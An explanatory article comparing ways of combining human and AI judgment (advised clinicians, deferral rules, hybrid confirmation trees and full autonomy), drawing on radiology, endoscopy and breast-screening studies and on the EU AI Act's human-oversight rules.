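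Campagner and colleagues found the same combination in three more of the seven clinical studies they analysed. In all four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. They argue that the team loses the benefit of human judgment when users rely on the AI too much.

The knee counts suggest that Human Correction failed because of the opposite problem, under-reliance. When their first answer was right, the radiologists gave in to wrong advice in only 21 of 223 cases (9%), but when it was wrong, they refused correct advice in 238 of 284 (84%).

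In signal detection terms, their d′ was about 0.33 and their c about 1.15, compared with 0.43 and 0.63 for the woman in the running example. They were slightly worse than she is at recognising correct advice, and much more reluctant to accept any. If they had accepted all the AI's advice, they would have been as accurate as the AI. With the same d′ and the best possible readiness to accept advice, they would have been right about 81% of the time, just above the AI's 80%.

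Campagner and colleagues also describe the trap more cautiously, as people failing to identify the cases in which the AI is wrong. They call these "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of someone who has just broken a leg, which an observer can see but a formula leaves out. With a d′ of 0.33, the radiologists were poor at identifying such cases, but there is no sign in the counts that the AI's strength had made them defer to it.

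A strong AI could still have done harm that these counts don't measure. A radiologist who expects the AI's opinion may examine the scan less carefully before giving a first answer, making that answer less accurate. Only a comparison with radiologists who never expected help would show this effect.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Campagner and colleagues recommend making AI advice harder to accept, for instance by having people answer before they see it or by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong. The radiologists already answered before seeing the advice. Making them more reluctant to accept it would probably have lowered their accuracy further, though withholding only wrong advice could not have hurt.

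### Where the condition held

The other six studies support the same interpretation. Three come from one large project in which clinicians across Europe judged bleeding risk, inflammation or ulcerative colitis from endoscopic videos or images. The last two columns, which are based on the published counts, cover only cases in which the AI contradicted the clinician's first answer.

| Study | Clinicians | AI | Together | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
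|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 37% | 15% |
| Inflamed bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 77% | 36% |
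| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 81% | 10% |

In the first four studies, clinicians gave in to wrong advice in 9% to 15% of cases, less often than in the studies of colitis and colorectal lesions, where the team was more accurate than either the clinician or the AI alone. We would expect the opposite if strong AI stopped people from correcting its mistakes. In all four studies, clinicians also rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them.

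The study of colorectal lesions contrasts most clearly with the knee scans. In it, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. When they kept their own answer, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong. They accepted more than a third of the wrong advice, the highest share in the table, but still beat the AI by seven points and their own first answers by three. Their d′ was about 1.09, three times that of the radiologists, and they were much more willing to accept advice. A team can therefore follow many wrong recommendations and still achieve complementarity, as long as it accepts enough of the correct ones.

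The colitis study shows that a team can also reject most correct advice and do well. Clinicians rejected 345 correct recommendations and accepted 174, so they failed a common test of "appropriate reliance". But they were already more accurate than the AI, and they were usually right when they overruled it.

Only part of the gain in that study came from the AI's advice. The clinicians' final answers included 70 more correct ones than their first answers. Switching to the AI's answer accounts for 33 of these, because 174 switches corrected an error and 141 introduced one. The other 37 come from cases where the clinician and the AI had agreed and the clinician then changed the answer. In those cases, clinicians may have noticed something when they looked again, which they could have done without an AI. A control group that took a second look without advice would show how much of the improvement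 came from looking again.

The gain was largest for the spinal X-rays, but only seven orthopaedists took part and they judged 12 images, so a few easy or difficult images could account for much of that gain.

In each of the three successful studies, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. This matches the meta-analysis, and the cause is just as uncertain. A strong AI sets a higher standard to beat, but we can't tell from these studies whether it also makes complementarity harder to achieve in some other way. There are only seven of them, and four differ from the other three in subject matter as well as in whether the people or the AI were more accurate.

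### Help across diverse tasks

The clinicians in these studies knew their field and worked with AI systems about as accurate as they were. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the people had no special training and the AI was much more accurate than they were. The study used 1,886 questions on general and expert knowledge, long texts, factual claims and attempts at deception, and recruited more than 420 people online. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model already well behind the best models.

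On the main test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the people who answered each question without help was right 49.9% of the time. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which to believe could have gained only about nine points over the AI. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5% of questions, so people and the AI often failed on the same questions.

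The researchers then offered help on questions where the AI was least confident. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. With 122 test questions, a lead of 0.6 points over the AI means very little. The gain over working alone is more interesting, because it depended on whether the AI was right:

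| Questions | Gain from help | p |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer was right | 17.4 points | 0.006 |
| The AI's answer was wrong | 5.3 points | 0.213 |

Since the AI was right on 37.7% of these questions, about two thirds of the overall gain came from them. People mostly improved by adopting the AI's correct answers, which can bring them to the AI's level but not beyond it. To beat the AI, they would have had to do better on the questions it got wrong.

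Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance. The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for that. If people had blindly followed wrong suggestions, they should have become less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but if anything they became slightly more accurate. However, people rarely knew the answers to these questions without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The researchers' reading of individual responses is stronger evidence. They found that people fixated on the AI's first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was right, and that on tedious questions they used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

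Another kind of help had the AI break each question into smaller ones, without showing people a finished answer. People answered the smaller questions where the AI's confidence was low, and the AI combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions about facts that people could look up, but lowered it by 41.7 points on a set of difficult science questions. Each figure comes from 30 or fewer questions.

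The method made no difference when people had to judge whether an AI was being deceptive. The model broke the subject of the conversation into smaller questions, for instance about the gardening advice in it, but none of them addressed whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. This is a serious weakness if people are to use such help to supervise AI. Yet people may have the most to add in detecting deception, since in some of these tasks they noticed signs of everyday fraud or manipulation that the model missed, though the model was better at finding technical threats.

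Accuracy on the full test rose from 68.9% to 69.3% when the choice between the person's answer and the AI's was based on how confident each was. The experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting an improvement that small, so it doesn't show whether the gain is real. It also tested only one model and included no experts in the harder subjects, who might have correctly answered more of the questions the AI got wrong.

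### Is complementarity the right goal?

Some researchers doubt that a team should have to beat both of its members. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, set out four objections to using complementarity as the sole standard:

- It has no clear theory behind it that explains how people and AI should combine what they know.
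- Researchers can measure it only once they know the correct answers, so it can't tell a doctor whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her.
- It compares accuracy and nothing else. Two very poor judges can achieve it by being slightly less poor together, and a good average can conceal more errors for one group of patients.
- It ignores the size of the gain and what it costs. A team that improves by a tenth of a point after twice the work passes the test as easily as one that halves its errors.

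Vaccaro and colleagues, whose meta-analysis made the standard prominent, accept part of this criticism, noting that rare errors can have extremely serious consequences in fields such as radiology and bail decisions. Suppose that, among a thousand patients, an AI alone misses 10 cancers and raises 40 false alarms, while a doctor with the AI misses 4 and raises 60. The AI makes 50 errors and the team 64, so the team doesn't meet the standard. But if a missed cancer is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's errors add up to 240 and the team's to 140. Vaccaro and colleagues also say that where law or ethics rules out full automation, it makes sense to ask only whether the person does better with the AI than alone.

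Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity but give it a smaller role. They argue that a patient or regulator has good reason to accept a team's answer if the team's way of working is reliable. A record of beating both the person and the AI is one piece of evidence for that reliability, along with tests on new groups of patients, proper training, and monitoring after updates. Complementarity is not necessary for reliability, because no team can beat an AI that never makes a mistake, yet a doctor who always follows such an AI is perfectly reliable. It is also not sufficient, because a team can beat two unreliable members and still be unreliable.

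This answers the objections well, but it may still overstate what complementarity shows about reliability. A patient deciding whether to believe a diagnosis needs to know how often the team is right. Whether the AI alone would have been right more often matters mainly to the hospital, which decides how to use it. To find out, the hospital needs to compare the team with the AI alone, but most experiments on generative AI only compare the team with the person alone.

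For that choice, complementarity is most useful as a measure of how much human involvement raises or lowers accuracy. In the knee study, the radiologists' final answers were three points less accurate than the AI's. A hospital might accept that loss to keep a doctor responsible for each diagnosis. It might also accept it because the radiologists avoided the worst mistakes, but it would need evidence that they did. The published counts don't provide that evidence because they don't distinguish missed injuries from false alarms.

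## How an advised person compares with deferral, independent votes and full autonomy

If a hospital's doctors use an AI aid badly, the hospital has options besides accepting the problem or removing the doctors from the decision. It could use a rule to send each case either to the AI or to a doctor. It could also have a doctor and the AI judge every case separately, and call in a second doctor when they disagree. These arrangements can differ a good deal in accuracy, labour and chances to stop an error, even with the same doctors and the same AI.

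### Four structures, step by step

An advised person sees the machine's answer and then decides. The decision can draw on both her own information and the machine's, and she chooses how much weight to give each. She can correct the machine, and its answer may prompt her to correct herself, but nobody corrects her final answer. Every case takes one person's time, and the machine's help does not necessarily reduce it. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists took slightly longer with AI.

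Under **deferral**, a rule assigns each case to either the machine or a person to decide. Each decision therefore uses only one side's information, and neither can correct the other. People do less work as the machine decides a larger share of cases, and the cases it decides get an answer at once.

With independent judgments, a person and a machine answer the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. The decision is based on two or three answers, without the evidence behind them. The second person can correct a mistake by either of the first two, unless both gave the same wrong answer. Every case needs at least one person, and disputed cases have to wait for another. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gave this arrangement its name.

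Full autonomy uses only the machine's data. It needs no human labour on individual cases, but nobody can correct errors in them. People still have to monitor and update the system.

Suppose the tie-breaker in the running example is also right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the aid are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.560.
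- The first person is right, the aid is wrong, and the tie-breaker is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the aid is right, and the tie-breaker is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The total is 82.6%, and the tree needs a second person in 38% of cases. The table compares the four structures over a hundred questions. The aid alone gets 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Structure | Human judgments | Correct answers | Aid's errors corrected | Aid's correct answers lost |
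|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person | 100 | 75.4 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Deferral, if she is equally good at every question | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Deferral, if the rule knows which half she is good at | 50 | 85 | 9 | 4 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 138 | 82.6 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Full autonomy | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The advised person corrects more of the aid's errors than the tree does, but she ranks last because she also rejects about twice as many of its correct answers.

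### When the tree beats the machine

The tree is a majority vote of two people and a machine, with the third vote skipped when the first two agree. Three people voting under the same rule would be right 78.4% of the time in the running example and would need 2.42 human judgments per question instead of 1.38. If errors are independent, the tree is more accurate than the three-person vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a single person.

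It is harder for the tree to beat the machine. Two people who agree can outvote the aid, which makes sense only if their joint evidence is stronger. In the running example, their likelihood ratio is (7/3)² ≈ 5.4 and the aid's is 4, so they should win. In general, if each person is right with probability p, the tree is more accurate than the machine only when the machine's accuracy is below

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

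which is 84.5% here. With a better machine than that, the second person lowers accuracy.

This limit assumes independent errors, but people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues model this by letting one person copy another's answer with some probability and otherwise judge independently. If the tie-breaker in the running example copies the first person half the time, the tree's accuracy drops from 82.6% to 76.3%. If the tie-breaker copies on about a fifth of the questions, the tree's accuracy drops to 80%, the same as the aid's.

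The same researchers tried the tree on six datasets of skin cancer diagnoses, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of rearrest. It beat a vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat votes of 15 people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, including the one on rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than the people. In five of the six, people's answers were more like other people's than like the machine's.

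The tree also lets an organisation choose which errors to favour, by changing the threshold at which the machine reports a positive. If the machine calls every mole malignant, a patient goes untreated only when both doctors say the mole is harmless, whereas if it calls every mole harmless, a patient is treated only when both doctors say "malignant". Thresholds in between give a range of compromises, which a vote among people with fixed habits can't offer.

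### The tree against AI advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice on ten datasets of over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin and bowel lesions, judging reviews and news headlines, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The researchers simulated the tree's decisions using answers people had given without AI, forming every possible pair of people for each case. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

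The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. Four of the ten individual intervals include zero, so the consistent direction across datasets is more convincing than any single result.

Explaining the advice did not change the results much. Four of the datasets included 16 versions of the task in which people saw explanations, adding another 50,390 judgments. The tree was clearly better in 11 of these versions, about equal in two and worse in three. All three came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, too close to chance to be useful tie-breakers.

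The difference between the tree and advice arises when the first person and the AI disagree:

| | Advised people | Tie-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The tree therefore did worse than advised people on the cases the AI got wrong, by about 12 points. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. In a hundred cases, the AI disagreed with the first person on about 34, and was right on about 21 of those and wrong on about 13. Advised people were right on roughly 17.5 of the 34, and the tree on 21. Always following the AI would also have given 21 right answers, so on these averages the tree did about as well as the AI alone would have.

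The abstract of *Beyond AI advice* attributes the tree's advantage to people's inability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. The average rates suggest that reluctance to side with the AI mattered more. The signal detection formulas give d′ ≈ 0.48 and c ≈ −0.31 for the tie-breakers, compared with 0.43 and 0.63 for the advised people. The tie-breakers' answers separated correct AI answers from wrong ones hardly any better, but they agreed with the AI much more often, because the tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend and didn't know what the AI had said. This is only a rough reading, since averages over groups can distort d′.

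The 82.6% in the running example depends on independence. If the tie-breaker chose the aid's answer at the rates in the table, the tree would fall to 79.6%, just below the aid.

### Does the extra person make the comparison fair?

The tree requires more human labour than having one advised person decide. In the ten datasets, it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation has to weigh this extra labour against the gain in accuracy.

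Labour alone doesn't explain the result in the running example. If staff had time for only a hundred judgments per hundred questions, the tree could handle about 72 questions and the aid could decide the other 28 alone. Overall accuracy would be 82%, still above the advised person's 75.4%. An organisation that can't let the aid decide alone would have to leave 28 questions unanswered or hire more people.

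Most of the gain doesn't require a second person, however. If the advised woman accepted all of the aid's answers, she would be right 80% of the time, which accounts for 4.6 of the tree's 7.2 extra points. The remaining 2.6 points require 38 extra judgments per hundred questions, or about 15 for each additional correct answer. That may be worth doing to decide whether someone has cancer, but not to decide whether a hotel review is fake.

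A fairer opponent for the tree would be an advised person who can also call on a colleague. Suppose the woman answers first, sees the aid's answer, and needs a second opinion only when she wants to overrule it. She overrules the aid 27 times in a hundred questions. If an independent colleague decides those cases, accuracy is

0.560 + 0.082 + 0.270 × 0.7 = 83.1%,

where 0.082 comes from the correct advice she accepts. This arrangement is slightly more accurate than the tree and needs 11 fewer second opinions, because the advice she accepts is right about 75% of the time, more often than a tie-breaker would be. *Beyond AI advice* doesn't test it. It would lose its advantage if the prospect of advice made people's first answers worse, which the tree avoids by keeping the AI's answer from them.

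Accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. In the running example, the tree's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.38 × t, where t is the tie-breaker's accuracy on disputed questions. An expert who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 90%, and a novice who is right 60% of the time would lower it to 79%. In five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted them into low, middle and high performers. Compared with AI advice, low performers gained 17 points when a high performer broke the tie, and high performers lost 2.9 points when a low performer did. A clinic could therefore let junior doctors judge first and use senior doctors only for disagreements, though it would have to pay for their time.

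A real tie-breaker would probably know that a colleague and a machine had disagreed, whereas the people in the datasets answered without knowing that a case was disputed. That knowledge might make someone look more carefully, or it might lead them to guess which answer came from the machine. Only a live trial could show which effect is stronger.

### How deferral is learned

A deferral rule tries to send people the cases they will judge better than the machine. Developers start with past cases for which they know the correct answer, the machine's answer and a person's answer. From these they train one model to estimate how likely the machine is to be right about a new case, and another to do the same for the person. The rule gives the case to the person if

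(her chance of being right) − (cost of her time) > (machine's chance of being right),

with the cost measured in the same units as a correct answer. Developers can also train the machine and the rule together, so that the machine concentrates on the cases it will keep.

If the woman in the running example is right 70% of the time on every question, the deferral rule gives every question to the aid, and deferral becomes full autonomy. If she is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 50% of the other half, a perfect rule gives her the first half and achieves 85% accuracy with half the labour. An advised person could achieve the same accuracy by keeping her own answer only when she feels sure. She knows how sure she is after looking at the question, while the rule has to predict this before she looks.

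That prediction has to be good. Suppose the rule gives her half of the questions, and three quarters of those are ones she is good at. She is then right on

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

of them. The aid would have done equally well, so her work adds nothing. If the rule sorts any worse than this, the aid would do better alone.

Breast screening provides a practical example. Vara (2026), a company that sells screening software, describes *decision referral*, in which the AI settles the cases it is very confident about and leaves harder ones to a radiologist. A safety net warns of likely cancers, so the radiologist gets some advice too. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports these results on a test set of past examinations:

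| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average unaided radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The combination of AI and radiologist outperformed either alone, and the AI could have cleared 63% of the examinations without a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues' radiology data also favour dividing cases between the AI and radiologists, since they imply that few cases should go to a radiologist assisted by AI.

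### Where deferral fails

No person reviews a case that the machine keeps, so deferral is most dangerous when the machine is confident and wrong. A patient may have told her doctor about a lump, but that can't help if the deferral rule uses only the image and the image looks normal. Her report is the missing evidence in the overlap model, and under deferral it can affect the decision only if her case happens to go to a doctor.

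A rule can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI in the English health service. When the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the examinations differed too much from the earlier ones. Software updates cause a similar problem. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one version of a screening AI gave its highest score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. If a clinic sends every 10 for closer reading, installing the update would change which women get that reading.

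If people see only the cases that are difficult for the machine, their past accuracy on a mix of cases may not predict how well they do now. They also lose practice on ordinary cases and may lose skills they would need if the machine broke down.

### Separating roles in radiology

In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol proposed that radiologists and AI should stop working on the same task together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial. Rajpurkar's main reason is that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". He and Topol offer three models:

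- **AI first:** the AI prepares material, such as a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** some cases go entirely to the AI, some to a radiologist, and some to both.

They expect hospitals to switch between ways of dividing work between AI and doctors. A trauma centre might have AI read chest X-rays first at night, but have the doctor read them first when it is training junior radiologists.

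Of Rajpurkar and Topol's three models, only case allocation is deferral. The other two divide the work within a case, and don't always prevent the problems that Rajpurkar and Topol want to avoid. If the AI goes first and its summary leaves out the patient's cough, the radiologist reads the image without that information and has no advice to reject. Going first protects her judgement better because the AI can't influence the diagnosis she has already made, but this also means the AI can't correct her mistakes.

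The proposal is more a research plan than a finding. It calls for pilot programmes to measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues' first review offers little guidance, because the experiments it covered rarely divided a task in advance.

### What the breast-screening trials tested

Many European screening programmes already use independent judgments. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that two radiologists in Germany read each mammogram separately, and a consensus conference may settle the result. Researchers have added AI at several points in this process, so "AI-supported screening" can refer to quite different structures.

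The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings. MASAI therefore combined advised people with a rule that decided how many would read each case, and the AI never decided a case alone.

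Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's final results. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by 20% or more. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, described this as a 12% reduction, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

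In the MASAI trial, screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, add that the AI reduced readings by 44%. The trial is good evidence that this package can replace two unaided radiologists. It can't show whether the gain came from the advice or from how the AI allocated readers, because no group received only one of them.

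*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that gave the AI more authority. The examinations of 31,301 women went through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read everything without AI. In the other, the AI alone cleared the examinations it rated low-risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The second process therefore combined deferral on low-risk cases with advice on the others. It reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per thousand women. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, and did not meet the trial's criterion for recalls. The trial was not randomised, but reading every examination both ways allows a close comparison. According to Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*,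 the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones.

Two other projects come closer to the tree. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result and the AI served as a third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This found more cancers than conventional reading. Unlike in the tree, the AI could not clear a case. In the Google project, researchers simulated replacing the second reader with AI, which is almost exactly the tree. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%, but these are calculations from old mammograms.

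| Study | Design | Structure | Can the AI clear a woman alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised | One or two advised readers, depending on the AI's score | No |
| Spanish trial | Paired | Deferral of low-risk cases, two advised readers for the rest | Yes |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Prospective, not randomised | Independent readers and a conference | No |
| Google in England | Simulation | AI as an independent second reader | No |

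Ciurescu and colleagues conclude from 26 studies that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to sort cases, but not to replace the radiologist. Their caution is reasonable because AI alone detected 73.3% of cancers on average, and its accuracy varied so much that a programme can't assume it will get the average result. They still describe interval-cancer results as awaited because their search ended in 2025.

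A much larger trial, called EDITH, has just started. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* reports that the health service invited the first of nearly 700,000 women in November 2026. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, EDITH will test whether most images need one specialist instead of two. NHS England promises that a specialist will still see every scan, which rules out the kind of deferral in the Spanish trial. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists warns that EDITH won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

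### What full autonomy gains and loses

Full autonomy is the fastest of the four structures, and its cost hardly rises with the number of cases. It is also consistent. An AI can examine every pixel of an image without getting tired or distracted, as Knowable Magazine notes, whereas a radiologist may judge the same image differently on another day. Full autonomy also leaves no one in a position to ignore the AI's correct answers.

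Consistency is a drawback when the machine is wrong. Different radiologists make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. A machine with a badly set threshold makes the same mistake at every clinic that uses it until someone notices. The mistake takes longer to notice when nobody judges any cases independently, because there is nothing to compare the machine's answers with. So an organisation that automates fully should still pay people to judge a random sample of cases.

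The loss of case knowledge can matter even if the machine is clearly better on average. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that detects 95% of the nodules in lung scans when radiologists detect 90%. He argues that replacing the radiologists would be a mistake, because they would find some of the nodules the AI missed. If their misses were independent, the two together would find 99.5%. That is the most favourable case, since some nodules are hard for everybody. Accepting every finding from either of them would also combine their false alarms, so someone still has to decide which findings are real.

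### Who answers for the decision

An advised person is responsible for her own decision. In the tree, the person responsible is whoever gave the deciding human answer, which is the first person if she agreed with the machine and the tie-breaker if she didn't. Under deferral, no human decides the cases left to the machine. A woman whose cancer the AI missed could complain only about the people who built the system, chose it or set its threshold, none of whom saw her mammogram.

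Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

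The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives two new dates for high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Apart from the rule on identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to decide every case. An organisation might comply with deferral, or even with full autonomy, if someone can watch the system and step in. It might also appear to comply by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. Critics usually object that such nominal checks change who gets the blame without changing the decisions. If an employee has ten seconds per case and a manager who questions every reversal, they have the legal power to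 overrule the machine but little chance to use it.

Acceptance rates can show that an overseer is missing a machine's errors. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees medical AI at a technology company, tells Knowable Magazine that she would talk to radiologists who accept an AI's result 99 times in 100 when it is only 95% accurate. They overrule it once, so at least four of its five errors get through. But a lower acceptance rate doesn't show that the overseer is catching errors, because a person can overrule a machine often and still pick the wrong cases. A better test is to slip in cases the machine is known to get wrong and count how many the overseer catches.

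The objection is weaker when a person judges the case before she knows the machine's answer, because she can't approve an answer she hasn't seen. Berger and colleagues present this as a strength of the tree, in which at least one person has always reached the final answer independently. But in their data, advised people rejected the machine's wrong answers far more often than the tie-breakers did, which favours advice if the purpose of oversight is to stop the machine's errors.
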